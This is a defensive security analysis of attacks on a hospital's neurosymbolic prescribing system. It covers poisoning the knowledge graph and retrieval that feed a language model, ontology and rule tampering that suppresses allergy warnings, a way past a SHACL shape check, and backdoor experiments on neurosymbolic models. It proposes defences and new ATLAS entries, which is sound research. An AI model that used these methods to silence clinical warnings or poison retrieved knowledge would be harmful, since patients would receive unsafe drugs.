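Comparing the graph with known facts is more promising in principle, but it did not lower the attack's success rate in the one test here. The test removed relations that contradicted a prepared table of 145 official values. The attack's false claims were about where a rule applied, so the values in the table could not contradict them, and the planted passages still reached the model.

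In He's experiment, a second model also checked whether the cited text supported each sentence of the finished answer, and the system withheld any answer that failed. With this check alone, the attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time, mainly because the system refused 72% of the attacked questions. Its accuracy on unattacked questions fell from 90% to 15%. If a supplier advertises a low attack success rate, a hospital should therefore also ask for the refusal rate and the accuracy on unattacked questions.

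Structural changes in the graph might be a better signal than wording. An alert could go off if a new entity gains many links within a few days, if one person's record splits in two, or if a new article removes an old warning. None of these studies tested such alerts. It would be hard for them to detect Zhao and colleagues' attack, which adds only a few triples between familiar entities, or to distinguish an attack from genuine new guidelines, which can change much of the graph at once.

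### Limits on who may write

Restricting write access to the graph stops the direct attacks, triple perturbation and Oracle Poisoning, because both require the attacker to add triples. The same limits should cover the summaries, ranking scores and embeddings, with a hash or digital signature to reveal tampering. Graphs that agents write to need further controls.

For attacks through documents, the limit has to apply before extraction. The hospital could keep its own copy of each approved text and compare any new version with it. This would reveal every edit made by TKPA or UKPA, even a change to a single word, because an exact comparison does not depend on meaning. Someone would still have to decide which edits were legitimate, which is manageable for a drug handbook that changes twice a year but much less so for Wikipedia.

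New guidelines need to be added quickly, because a prescribing assistant that ignores them also becomes dangerous. If a document claims to replace an existing rule, staff can check with the body that issued the rule. KEPo's invented report would fail that check, however convincing its history.

The hospital cannot restrict who writes clinical notes and letters as tightly, because patients and other clinics have to be able to supply information, but it can restrict what their text can change. A letter about patient 17 should be able to create triples about patient 17 but not about how drug X leaves the body. A program would enforce this limit on the extractor's output, so one planted letter could not affect every patient who takes the drug.

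The hospital can also use GragPoison's method of choosing targets. It could list the questions staff ask most often, find the relations that the most answers depend on, and have pharmacists review any change to those relations first.

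## What can a changed ontology or rule do?

A changed ontology or rule can remove thousands of correct warnings, create false ones or stop the reasoner. An attacker who makes such a change may not have to write anything false, unlike one who poisons a triple.

How an attacker can change a system's conclusions depends on its logic. Classical logic is monotonic, so adding a statement never removes a conclusion and deleting a statement never creates one. To silence a warning in such a system, an attacker has to delete or weaken a statement. Rule engines that treat missing facts as false are not monotonic, so a deletion can create a conclusion and an addition can remove one.

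### A deleted axiom

The hospital's warning about amoxicillin for patient 17 rests on this derivation:

1. Amoxicillin is an aminopenicillin (a triple).
2. Every aminopenicillin is a penicillin (the axiom Aminopenicillin ⊑ Penicillin).
3. So amoxicillin is a penicillin (from 1 and 2).
4. Patient 17 has an allergy to penicillin (a triple).
5. Patient 17 has an order for amoxicillin (a triple).
6. So the system warns against amoxicillin for patient 17 (from 3, 4 and 5, by the allergy rule).

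If someone deletes the axiom in line 2, the reasoner can no longer derive lines 3 and 6, though it doesn't conclude that amoxicillin is safe. It reports no error, because the ontology is still valid without that axiom.

Suppose a larger hospital stocks 40 drugs that its ontology connects to penicillin only through this axiom, and has 500 patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. The deletion then removes protection for up to 40 × 500 = 20,000 drug-patient pairs. The number may be lower because some patients will also have a separate allergy record for amoxicillin.

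Staff would see far fewer than 20,000 changes, because a warning appears only when someone orders the drug. If doctors order one of the 40 drugs for 1% of the allergic patients in a given month, five warnings go missing that month, and nobody is likely to notice.

### A false identity link

The Web Ontology Language (OWL), the usual standard for writing ontologies, expresses an identity link with the relation owl:sameAs. In the earlier example, a link joined two patients' records, but a false link between two drugs affects everyone who takes either drug.

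Suppose that the hospital's pharmacists have listed erythromycin as an alternative for patients who cannot take penicillin, and an attacker links it to amoxicillin:

1. Erythromycin is an alternative for patients with a penicillin allergy (a triple).
2. Amoxicillin is the same as erythromycin (the planted link).
3. So amoxicillin is an alternative for patients with a penicillin allergy (from 1 and 2).
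4. Amoxicillin is a penicillin (from the ontology, as before).
5. So erythromycin is a penicillin (from 2 and 4).
6. So the system warns against erythromycin if a doctor orders it for patient 17 (from 5, the allergy and the order).

The true warning about amoxicillin still appears, because the logic is monotonic and the attacker only added something. But the assistant now lists both amoxicillin and erythromycin as alternatives and warns against both. A doctor who knows that erythromycin is not a penicillin will override the false warning, and after a few false warnings may start to override the true ones.

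Identity links also spread, because if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. If the graph already has 12 linked names for amoxicillin, such as brand names and product codes, and 8 for erythromycin, one false link between the groups creates 12 × 8 = 96 false identities. Deleting the link may not undo the damage, because many systems save entailments in the graph to answer queries faster, and the copied facts stay there until the system recomputes them.

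### A planted contradiction

Erythromycin belongs to a family of antibiotics called macrolides. A careful ontology would include an axiom that no macrolide is a penicillin. An attacker can turn that axiom against the system by adding one triple, which puts amoxicillin in both families. In classical logic, anything at all then follows:

1. Amoxicillin is a penicillin (from the ontology).
2. Amoxicillin is a macrolide (the planted triple).
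3. So amoxicillin is not a penicillin (from 2 and the axiom that no macrolide is one).
4. Amoxicillin is a penicillin or patient 17 has no allergies (from 1, since an "or" statement is true if either half is).
5. So patient 17 has no allergies (from 3 and 4).

The same steps would prove that patient 17 is allergic to everything, so the conclusions are worthless. *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, by Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi, lists consistency checking among the standard services of an ontology reasoner. A reasoner such as HermiT will normally report the contradiction and stop, so one false triple about one drug can halt the warnings for every patient. If the ordering system treats "no answer" as "no warning", all the orders go through unchecked. The system should block or flag orders when it gets no answer, although an attacker who knows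 this can use the contradiction to delay prescribing.

A supplier can pass on a contradiction without seeing it. Suppose an attacker adds the axiom Aminopenicillin ⊑ Macrolide to a release. Aminopenicillins would then have to be both penicillins and macrolides, which is impossible, so the class can have no members. Logic permits empty classes, so the ontology is still consistent on its own. The contradiction appears only when the hospital loads its own triple that amoxicillin is an aminopenicillin. The supplier could find the problem before release by using a reasoner to test whether each class can have members, which Loesch and colleagues list as a separate task from checking consistency.

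The false identity link would cause the same contradiction in any ontology that has this axiom and classifies erythromycin as a macrolide. This is a good reason to write such axioms despite the risk, since the false identity goes unreported without them.

### A missing fact

Some rules draw a conclusion from the absence of a record. The hospital might add this one so that routine orders go through faster:

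*If patient p has an order for drug d, and the graph holds no allergy of p to a class that contains d, then clear d for p.*

If someone deletes patient 17's allergy, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Patient 17 has an order for amoxicillin (a triple).
2. The graph holds no allergy of patient 17 to a class that contains amoxicillin (a search that finds nothing).
3. So the system clears amoxicillin for patient 17 (from 1 and 2).

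A reasoner that treats missing facts as unknown could not take the second step. In a system that takes that step, the deletion turns a warning into an approval. Deleting the aminopenicillin axiom has the same effect on a larger scale, because the search no longer connects amoxicillin to a penicillin allergy. All 20,000 lost warnings could then become approvals.

Adding triples is also dangerous. Suppose the allergy rule makes an exception for patients who have completed desensitisation, a treatment that lets them tolerate a drug for a time. An attacker could cancel the warning for patient 17 by adding one false triple that records the treatment as completed. Forbidding the extractor to delete allergies, as suggested earlier, would not stop this. The hospital has to find every relation that appears after an "unless" or a "no" in its rules, and restrict who can add or delete triples that use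 it.

The hospital can also have staff record "no known drug allergies" as an explicit fact, with a date and a name. The rule would then clear a drug only if that fact or a reviewed allergy list were present, so a missing entry would no longer count as evidence that the patient has no allergies.

### An edited rule

Someone with a pharmacist's account can change what the system concludes without changing the graph or the ontology. For example, they could add a condition to the allergy rule, limiting it to allergies the hospital recorded in the past five years. Patient 17's allergy was recorded in 2019, so the warning would no longer appear by late 2026.

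The edited rule is syntactically valid and runs without errors. It also looks like a sensible way to reduce outdated alerts, and a reviewer would need some medical knowledge to object. The same problem arises if a language model adds or drops a condition when translating a written policy into a rule.

### Why a valid proof can mislead

If a pharmacist asks why the system cleared amoxicillin, it will show a valid derivation, as it did with the forged triple described earlier. The derivation can make the wrong answer more convincing than a bare "cleared", because the pharmacist may trust the premises as well as the reasoning, and a valid proof does not show that its premises are true. A missing warning is even harder to question because there is no conclusion, and so no derivation to examine.

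OWASP covers wrong but believable output in its Misinformation entry, now LLM07. The previous edition, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, also covers overreliance, in which users trust a model's output without checking it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 definition extends to incomplete information that influences a person, an automated workflow or an agent. A list of warnings with one missing fits that definition. The entry concerns language model output, so it applies when the ordering agent passes on the reasoner's conclusion. It does not strictly apply if a screen shows the reasoner's output directly, but the danger to the patient is the same.

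One of OWASP's remedies could make matters worse. The 2025 entry recommends retrieving verified information from trusted external databases, and the 2026 edition recommends authoritative and current sources. A drug ontology from a recognised supplier fits both descriptions. If an attacker has changed it, an agent that follows the advice will repeat the error and cite a reputable source for it. Cross-checking helps only if the second source does not get its drug classes from the same supplier.

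Experiments are needed to show how much a derivation sways clinicians. Loesch and colleagues found that researchers have not evaluated the explainability, robustness or logical correctness of neurosymbolic systems well enough. In the meantime, the hospital could display each premise's source and the date it last changed, and mark any step that relies on finding no record. A pharmacist who sees "no allergy found, record changed yesterday" could then check what changed.

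### Where ontologies and rules come from

The supplier of the drug ontology may build it on a public medical vocabulary, and hospitals may share packages of rules. An attacker can tamper with the vocabulary, the ontology or the rules before they reach a hospital.

This risk belongs under OWASP's Supply Chain entry, now LLM04. The previous version, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, covers models, datasets, software packages and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), but does not mention ontologies or rules. In one of its scenarios, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and alters an adapter before delivery. The deleted axiom is the same attack with an ontology in place of the adapter. Invicti lists "artifact-trust failure" in the scope of the 2026 entry, which is broad enough to cover an ontology file that a hospital loads without checking.

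Most of the measures in the 2025 entry carry over. The hospital can vet its suppliers, keep a signed inventory of components and verify each file before loading it. Ontologies are also easier to inspect than models, which OWASP describes as black boxes. Anyone with the right training can read an axiom, though they can't always see what follows from it.

Remote references are a particular weakness. An OWL ontology can import another by its web address, and that one can import more. A program may fetch all of them each time it starts, so the ontology it loads may differ from the one staff approved. MITRE ATLAS lists a similar attack on software, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109), in which the attacker publishes a harmless package, waits until enough people use it and then releases a malicious version.

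Changing a referenced file can change the meaning of data without changing the data file. In JSON-LD, a common format for graph data, a separate "context" file maps short names to full ones. If the hospital's records use the short name "allergy" and someone changes the context so that it means "family history of allergy", the same records produce different triples. The remedy for both problems is to keep a local copy of everything that staff reviewed, including the imports and contexts, and to block the reasoner from fetching anything else.

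### Accidents, vandalism and attacks

Hospital alerts have failed in these ways by accident. In 2016 Adam Wright and colleagues described several cases from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. An alert about thyroid tests for patients on the heart drug amiodarone stopped working after another system changed the drug's internal identifier. A lead-screening alert for children stopped after someone inadvertently edited its rule. A fault in an outside drug classification system caused another alert to suggest drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking one. These cases show that changes to identifiers, rules and drug classes can affect care.

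Public graphs attract deliberate damage. Stefan Heindorf and colleagues reported in 2015 that they had found more than 100,000 cases of vandalism among 24 million manual edits to Wikidata, or about 0.4%. About 58% affected text, such as labels and descriptions, and the rest affected structured content, such as triples. They identified the cases largely through edits that other users had reversed, so the count would miss subtle changes that nobody caught. The number of edits is also a poor guide to the harm, because Wikidata stores "subclass of" as an ordinary statement, and one such edit can reclassify thousands of items.

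The AI supply-chain attacks that OWASP and MITRE cite involve software and models. For example, attackers compromised a component of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and developers who installed its nightly test version between 25 and 30 December 2022 could receive malware. The incident shows that attackers will use a trusted supplier to reach AI developers, but not how often they would alter an axiom. Altering an axiom requires knowledge of the subject and brings less obvious rewards than stealing passwords.

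### Signing a release

A digital signature lets the hospital check that a file is the one the supplier approved. Graph data makes this harder because two programs can write the same triples in a different order and give different labels to blank nodes, which are nodes without a permanent name. Ontologies contain many blank nodes, since programs create them when they break a complex axiom into triples. An ordinary hash can therefore change when another program saves the file, even if the content stays the same.

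Longley (2024), in *RDF Dataset Canonicalization*, sets out a standard solution for RDF, the format for triples that OWL uses. It produces a canonical form, meaning one agreed way of writing any given graph:

1. The program computes a hash for each blank node from the statements that mention it.
2. If two nodes have the same hash, it follows their links outward to tell them apart.
3. It gives every blank node a standard label based on the results.
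4. It writes each statement on a line of its own and sorts the lines.

Two graphs produce the same text only if they are identical apart from their blank node labels. The supplier can hash and sign that text, but the standard does not define a signature, so the two sides have to agree on one. Because the method works on the triples rather than the file, it would also reveal the altered JSON-LD context, which a signature on the JSON-LD file alone would not.

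Longley warns that an attacker can construct graphs that take an extremely long time to process, and expects programs to abort on them by default. A signature covers only the graph the supplier signed, so anything the ontology imports needs its own signature. An old release still has a valid signature, so an attacker could serve it to a hospital that needs a newer release with more warnings, unless the hospital also checks version numbers. As noted earlier, a signature also doesn't reveal a change the attacker made before the supplier signed.

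### A harmful change that passes a shape check

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a standard for checking whether graph data has the expected form. A "shape" might require every patient to have exactly one date of birth. SHACL would catch a deleted allergy if the hospital had a shape requiring each patient to have either a recorded allergy or a statement that none is known.

A shape can also require every drug class to have a parent, which would catch the deleted axiom:

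```
:DrugClassShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass :DrugClass ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path rdfs:subClassOf ;
        sh:minCount 1
    ] .
```

An attacker can get past this shape by moving the class instead of removing its parent:

```
Before:  :Aminopenicillin rdfs:subClassOf :Penicillin .
After:   :Aminopenicillin rdfs:subClassOf :Antibiotic .
```

Aminopenicillin still has a parent, so the data passes. The reasoner can no longer infer that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and the warnings disappear as before. The new axiom is also true, since aminopenicillins are antibiotics, and a reviewer who checked every statement in the release against a textbook would find no mistake.

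A more specific shape could require aminopenicillin to have penicillin as its parent. That would stop this attack, but it duplicates the axiom. This duplication makes sense for the few dozen axioms that the most serious warnings depend on, provided that the supplier cannot edit the shapes. Doing it for the whole ontology would double the maintenance.

### Comparing conclusions before and after

The most direct defence is the one suggested earlier, comparing what the reasoner derives from the old and new versions. If O is the old ontology with its rules, O′ the new version, D the hospital's data and Cn(X) everything that follows from X, then:

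lost = Cn(O ∪ D) − Cn(O′ ∪ D)

gained = Cn(O′ ∪ D) − Cn(O ∪ D)

For the moved class, the lost set includes "every aminopenicillin is a penicillin" and all the warnings that depended on it. The gained set is empty, because the old ontology already implied that aminopenicillins are antibiotics. A hospital that checked only new conclusions would therefore miss the attack.

An ontology can have infinitely many consequences, so in practice the comparison covers a chosen list, such as the parents of every named class and the warnings for a set of test orders. Inventing one patient for each recorded type of allergy and ordering every drug for each of them makes a better test than using last month's real orders. The invented patient with a penicillin allergy would lose 40 warnings, whereas only five might change in the real orders. The hospital still needs a separate check on real records to detect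 the deletion of one person's allergy.

Running the reasoner twice need not be slow for a drug ontology. Loesch and colleagues describe EL, a restricted family of ontology languages that supports large ontologies with extensive class hierarchies, and ELK, a reasoner optimised for it. Reviewing the results takes more work. A legitimate release can change thousands of conclusions, so the program should group them by the axioms responsible. If twenty thousand lost warnings have one common cause, a reviewer can then easily investigate them together instead of searching an unsorted list.

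The comparison can miss a gradual attack. If the hospital stops any release that removes more than 1,000 warnings, an attacker could reclassify one drug per release, remove up to 500 warnings each time and reach the full 20,000 after 40 releases. Comparing each release with an older approved version as well as the latest one would reveal the trend. But if the ontology was already corrupt when first installed, every comparison would use a corrupt baseline. Pharmacists therefore need to check the first release against a list of warnings that they know should appear.

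### Reasoning that tolerates contradiction

A reasoner can also continue past a contradiction instead of halting. One method finds the "repairs", the consistent versions of the data left after removing as little as possible. If the axioms are treated as fixed, the planted contradiction has two repairs. One keeps the triple that amoxicillin is an aminopenicillin and drops the planted triple, and the other does the reverse.

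The system then needs a policy for conclusions that follow from only one repair. A cautious reasoner accepts a conclusion only if it follows from every repair, so it would discard the warning for patient 17, which follows only from the first. The attacker could then use a contradiction to suppress one chosen warning while the rest of the system ran normally, which is harder to notice than a halt.

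A hospital should use different policies for warnings and clearances. The reasoner could issue a warning if any repair supports it, but clear a drug only if every repair supports clearing it. This would produce some false warnings, such as macrolide warnings for amoxicillin, and someone would still have to find and remove the planted triple. The method does nothing against a deleted axiom, a moved class or an edited rule, because these changes need not create a contradiction.

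### Proposed entries for ontologies and rules

As the earlier test showed for the deleted axiom, ATLAS covers how an attacker gets in but not how to defend against the attack. Its entry AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) describes malicious data as either the result of poisoned training data or a carrier of traditional malware, and an ontology with one weakened axiom is neither. Two new sub-techniques would pass the test.

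| Proposed entry | What the attacker does | Defence the entry should add |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology Tampering | Adds, deletes, moves or weakens an axiom to change what a reasoner concludes from correct facts | Compare conclusions before and after each release; fix the versions of all imports |
| Rule Tampering | Changes a rule's conditions, exceptions or action while keeping the rule valid | Test the rule on cases with known answers; require approval from a second subject expert |

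Both could be listed under Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), next to Modify Prompt Construction Logic. MITRE defines Manipulate AI Model as changing a model or the components bundled with it, so MITRE would have to widen the definition to include separate knowledge that the system reasons from. The sub-technique already proposed for false identity links should remain distinct.

The OWASP LLM Top 10 needs no new entry for changed ontologies or rules, because Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning, and Misinformation are together broad enough to cover them. An example of an ontology or rule package under Supply Chain would make this clear to developers.

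Neither proposed sub-technique should have a maturity rating yet, because even Feasible, the lowest level on the MITRE ATLAS scale, requires a research result. The derivations above prove what a reasoner would conclude after each change, but they don't show that an attacker could get the change past a supplier's or a hospital's reviewers. The Boston cases don't justify the higher Realized rating, because it requires an attacker and they had none. The Data entry's Realized rating doesn't apply to the proposals, because MITRE gave it to a broader technique.

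Anyone proposing the technique to ATLAS should therefore include a published experiment. For example, researchers could make the aminopenicillin change in a copy of a real drug ontology, hide it among the edits of a normal release and measure how often reviewers and tools found it. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS now has a simpler process for outsiders to submit techniques, so the proposer could send MITRE the proposal and the result together.

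## Does symbolic reasoning protect the neural part?

Symbolic reasoning protects a neural network against attacks whose intended result breaks a rule, but not reliably against others. In one set of experiments, adding a reasoner reduced the success rate of some attacks from nearly 100% to zero and left others about as effective as before. The difference depended largely on which answers the rules allowed, which a defender can determine before any attack.

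Two kinds of attack matter here. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, for example by putting a patterned sticker on a drug packet so the ward's camera system misreads the name. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Neither attack changes the graph, the ontology or the rules.

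### Why rules might help

Suppose the camera system reads a drug's name and strength, and a rule lists the strengths each drug is sold in. An attacker's sticker makes the system read a packet of amoxicillin 500 mg as digoxin 500 mg. Digoxin is a heart drug whose tablets contain only a fraction of a milligram, so the rule rejects the combination. To get past the rule, the attacker has to change the strength reading too. If each change works 30% of the time and the two are independent, both work 9% of the time.

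Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, saw great potential in using symbolic parts to check a neural network's predictions. They also found that existing test methods only partly suit systems that combine neural and symbolic parts.

An attacker who knows the rules can choose a misreading that satisfies them. Erythromycin also comes in 500 mg tablets, so if a sticker makes the neural part read amoxicillin as erythromycin, the result passes the strength rule and the attacker needs to change only one reading. As in the earlier example of this misreading, the allergy rule then never fires, even though the reasoner applies the rules correctly.

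### How a rule can spread an error

Teso (2020) gave an early warning in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* In his example, a model reads two handwritten digits, each from 1 to 4, and a rule states that they add up to 5. The true digits are 1 and 4. For the first image, the network assigns a probability of 90% to 1 and 10% to 2. The second image is so unclear that each digit gets about 25%, with 4 very slightly ahead. The attacker then alters the first image to swap the probabilities of 1 and 2.

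| | Prediction without the rule | Prediction with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 1 and 4 (23%) | 1 and 4 (90%) |
| First image altered | 2 and 4 (23%) | 2 and 3 (90%) |

The attack changes one digit when there is no rule. Adding the rule, which is true throughout, forces the model to find a pair that adds up to 5, so it gets both digits wrong and is far more confident in the result.

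This depends on the second image being unclear. If the network had been 97% sure of the 4, with 1% for each other digit, the rule would have corrected the error. The pair 1 and 4 would score 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097, against 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for 2 and 3. The rule lets a confident reading override a less confident one. This helps when the confident reading is right, but does harm when an attacker has produced it.

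Teso concluded that strengthening a single network is not enough, because one fooled network can affect the outputs of the others. He also suggested that access to the rules might help an attacker find the smallest change that produces a chosen error.

### The backdoor experiments

Corallo, Conti and colleagues ran the first systematic test of backdoors in neurosymbolic models for *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, which appeared in September 2026. They used DeepProbLog, a logic programming language in which neural networks supply the probabilities of some facts. For each task they also trained an ordinary network with the same image encoder, data and training settings. The two models differed only in the last step, where DeepProbLog applied rules and the ordinary network used a learned layer. There were four tasks:

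- **Addition:** the model reads one handwritten digit and adds a known number from 0 to 9.
- **Multiplication:** the model multiplies the digit by the known number instead.
- **Clothing:** the model identifies an item in a picture, given a second item that it has to go with. The rules require the two to suit the same season and different parts of the body.
- **Driving:** the model detects 21 features of a traffic scene, such as obstacles, and the rules derive whether the car should go forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

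The attacker was a dishonest data supplier who altered 10% of the training examples by adding a trigger to the picture and changing the final answer. The attacker could not change the known number, the second item of clothing, the rules or the training procedure. The four triggers tested were a small patch, a slight warping of the whole image, a pattern hidden in the image's frequencies, and a faint reflection. The frequency trigger failed on both models in the arithmetic tasks.

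### Reachability

In a targeted attack, the trigger has to produce one chosen answer. The study links the success of such attacks to the target's reachability, which sets a ceiling on how often a fixed trigger can work:

R(y) = max over z of Pr[K(z, c) = y]

Here y is the target answer, z is the symbol the trigger makes the network produce, c is the information the attacker cannot change, and K is the set of rules. The attacker picks the z that leads to y in the largest share of cases.

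In addition with a target of 13, a trigger that makes every digit read as 5 gives the target only when the known number is 8. That happens one time in ten if all the known numbers are equally common. Any other digit also works with at most one known number, so the reachability of 13 is 10%. In multiplication, a trigger that makes every digit read as 0 always gives the answer 0, so 0 has a reachability of 100%. No two digits multiply to 13, so 13 has a reachability of zero.

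The table compares reachability, calculated from the test data, with the range of success rates across the triggers. The arithmetic rows leave out the failed frequency trigger.

| Task and target | Reachability | Success on ordinary network | Success on DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: 13 | 10.5% | 84–99.9% | 8–10% |
| Multiplication: 0 | 100% | 93–99.9% | 91–99.9% |
| Multiplication: 13 | 0% | 60–89% | 0% |
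| Clothing: bag | 81% | 58–99.9% | 56–82% |
| Clothing: T-shirt | 61% | 66–99% | 29–59% |
| Driving: go forward | 100% | 51–98% | 59–97% |
| Driving: go forward and stop | 0% | 42–99.7% | 0% |

The rules blocked every attempt to produce an impossible answer but gave almost no protection when the target was fully reachable. A bag goes with nearly everything, so it was a better target for an attacker than a T-shirt. The driving data contained no scene where taking no action was correct, but the rules allowed that response, and the patch trigger produced it 99% of the time.

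The lowest non-zero success rates probably overstate how well the attacks worked. The study's formula leaves out examples whose correct answer was already the target, but the reported results seem to include them. For example, multiplying by a known 0 always gives 0, yet the detailed results for target 0 count all 1,033 such examples as successes. In the addition task, six of the 100 possible pairs add up to the target, 13, so a trigger with no effect would score about 6%, as the failed frequency trigger did. DeepProbLog's 8–10% is therefore close to complete protection. The counting problem is too small to explain the large gaps between the two models.

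### Attacks that accept any wrong answer

The rules helped much less in untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts as a success. On the driving task, the two models' results differed by at most two percentage points for every trigger. In addition, the warping trigger worked 86% of the time on DeepProbLog and only 56% of the time on the ordinary network.

The attacker had trained the models to give an answer one higher than the right one. When the task is addition, the network can do this by misreading a digit. Given 5 + 8, it reads the 5 as a 6, and the rules correctly add 6 and 8 to get 14.

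Multiplication was harder to attack, with success rates of 0.6% to 52% on DeepProbLog and 80% to 91% on the ordinary network. The protection came partly from the attacker's poor choice of wrong answers, such as 41 for 5 × 8, since no digit multiplied by 8 gives 41. An attacker who knew the rule could relabel the example as 48, which the network can reach by reading the 5 as a 6, though the study didn't test this.

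### What the ceiling leaves out

Reachability assumes that the trigger has the same effect whatever the trusted information is. An attacker who can see that information may do better by choosing among several triggers. In the addition task, if they knew the second number was 8, they could use a trigger that makes the digit read as 5. They could reach the target of 13 in this way whenever the second number is from 4 to 9, which raises the ceiling from 10% to 60%. At the hospital, a staff member who can read a patient's order could choose a sticker to match it.

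The reasoner also did not stop the network from learning the trigger. The researchers examined the network inside DeepProbLog and found that images with the trigger formed a separate group with only 1% of the training data poisoned, even for targets that the rules blocked. A backdoor can therefore lie dormant in a system that passes every test of its final answers, and a later rule change, malicious or not, could make the backdoor's target reachable. The hospital should recalculate reachability whenever it edits a rule.

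In the ward camera example, suppose an attacker controls how the packet looks but not what the doctor ordered. If the only rule is the allergy rule, a sticker that makes every packet read as paracetamol prevents the warning for almost every patient, so the reachability of "no warning" is close to 100%. If the hospital adds a rule that the packet must match the order, and 8% of orders are for paracetamol, the sticker gets a wrong drug past both rules for at most 8% of orders. But an attacker who wants to delay treatment can use the same sticker to cause a mismatch on the other 92%.

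Corallo and colleagues suggest future research on adding trusted information of this kind. Their experiments used small image tasks, a single neurosymbolic framework and one altered image per example. They also assumed that the attacker could change only the final answers in the training data. A supplier that also labels the symbols could teach the network consistent but false symbols directly.

### Rules trained into the weights

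DeepProbLog applies its rules every time it answers. Logic Tensor Networks instead build the logic into the weights during training, as in the design described earlier. Each rule becomes a formula with a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network to make the formulas as true as possible.

*How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (Chiru, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested backdoors in this design. The model received two images of digits and had to give either their sum or the remainder after dividing the first by the second. In the main attacks, the attacker altered the images but left their labels correct, which makes the poisoned examples harder to spot. The stronger version adjusted the pixels in small steps towards a chosen wrong class and added a small square as the trigger.

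This attack succeeded at most about 15% of the time on remainders and had little effect on sums. When the attacker also changed the labels, success on remainders rose to about 75% (70% in the thesis's conclusion), while sums remained hard to attack. The rules alone can't explain this difference, because changing either digit always produces another valid sum.

When the attacker left the labels correct, the model's accuracy on normal sums fell from 95% to 50%, which a routine test would reveal. The thesis is inconsistent about whether changing the labels also reduced normal accuracy on remainders. It used 20,000 training images and one architecture, so it is weak evidence about how well rules in the weights protect a model in general.

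### Reasoning shortcuts

A model can satisfy its rules with wrong symbols even if nobody attacks it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car with a rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its developers train it only on whether it stops at the right times. The network may learn to report a red light whenever it sees either one, and every decision will still be correct because both symbols lead to the same action.

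The error becomes dangerous when the car gets a new rule allowing it to proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The network misclassifies a person as a red light, so the rule lets the car drive on.

This is one of the reasoning shortcuts mentioned earlier. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) explains that these shortcuts arise because the training data contain the right answers but not the right symbols, and several sets of symbols can lead to the same answers. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. If swapping two symbols changes none of the answers, training does not favour their intended meanings over the swapped ones.

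The ward camera could have the same fault. Suppose a rule requires an allergy check for penicillins and for cephalosporins, a related family of antibiotics, and the developers train the camera only on whether a check was necessary. The network could swap the two families without making a mistake. If pharmacists later limit the rule to penicillins, the system will require checks for cephalosporins but not for penicillins.

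A constraint check detects wrong symbols only when they break a rule, and shortcuts produce wrong symbols that satisfy the rules. The check is even weaker in DeepProbLog, where the program computes the answer from the symbols. The two always agree, so comparing them cannot expose an error in the symbols. Detecting these errors requires information that did not pass through the same network, such as the packet's barcode.

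The system's explanations are also affected, so the car would report that it stopped for a red light that isn't there. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians has the same weakness if it relies on the network's own "pedestrian" symbol. This also limits newer verification methods. Corallo and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Manginas and colleagues for checking whether small changes to an input can alter a probabilistic neurosymbolic model's answer. A model could pass that check and still attach the wrong meaning to its symbols.

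The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols themselves, for instance by having pharmacists record the drug family in a sample of packet photographs. Marconato and colleagues say that developers usually lack such labels and that shortcuts are hard to detect without them. Other remedies include training on several tasks that use the same symbols, and editing the rules. In *Constraint-Based Analysis*, a solver searches for every alternative meaning that the rules allow, and a second procedure adds constraints until the shortcuts disappear. This requires explicit rules, which the hospital has. The problem remains open in general. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) names matching meanings between neural and symbolic parts as one of the field's two major challenges.

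### Which entries apply?

ATLAS has covered evasion and backdoors since its early versions, and most of its techniques fit without changes. As before, the matching of attacks to techniques is a synthesis.

| Attack | ATLAS | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a packet so that the network reads the wrong drug | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043), Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Use as it stands |
| Planting a backdoor through training examples | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Use as it stands |
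| Showing the trigger to the finished system | Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | Use as it stands |
| Causing false alarms until staff lose trust in the system | Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Use as it stands |
| Working out which answers the rules allow | Discover AI Model Ontology (AML.T0013) | Reinterpret |
| Rewording a note so that the extractor writes the wrong triple | Evade AI Model, Craft Adversarial Data | Reinterpret |

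Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05 in the 2026 OWASP list, LLM04 in the 2025 edition) covers the backdoor. The 2026 list has no close match for a sticker that fools an image classifier, because the list deals with language model applications and the sticker contains no instruction.

The last row of the table needs reinterpreting because MITRE tags Evade AI Model and Craft Adversarial Data only for Predictive AI. The extractor is a language model, so a team that filters the matrix by Generative AI will not see either technique. But careful rewording can make the extractor misread a note, much as a sticker makes the camera misread a packet.

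MITRE rates "Evade AI Model" as Realized and "Insert Backdoor Trigger" as Demonstrated, but those ratings cover attacks on AI models in general. The evidence for backdoors in neurosymbolic models comes from small laboratory tasks and would support only a rating of Feasible.

The interface between network and reasoner arguably deserves its own entry. Corallo and colleagues cite a June 2026 paper by Manoj Parmar that treats perception, symbolic knowledge, reasoning, orchestration and data as separate attack surfaces, which makes it a closer precedent for a neurosymbolic threat model than their own study. The defence also differs, because testing the final answers can miss a backdoor whose effects the rules suppress.

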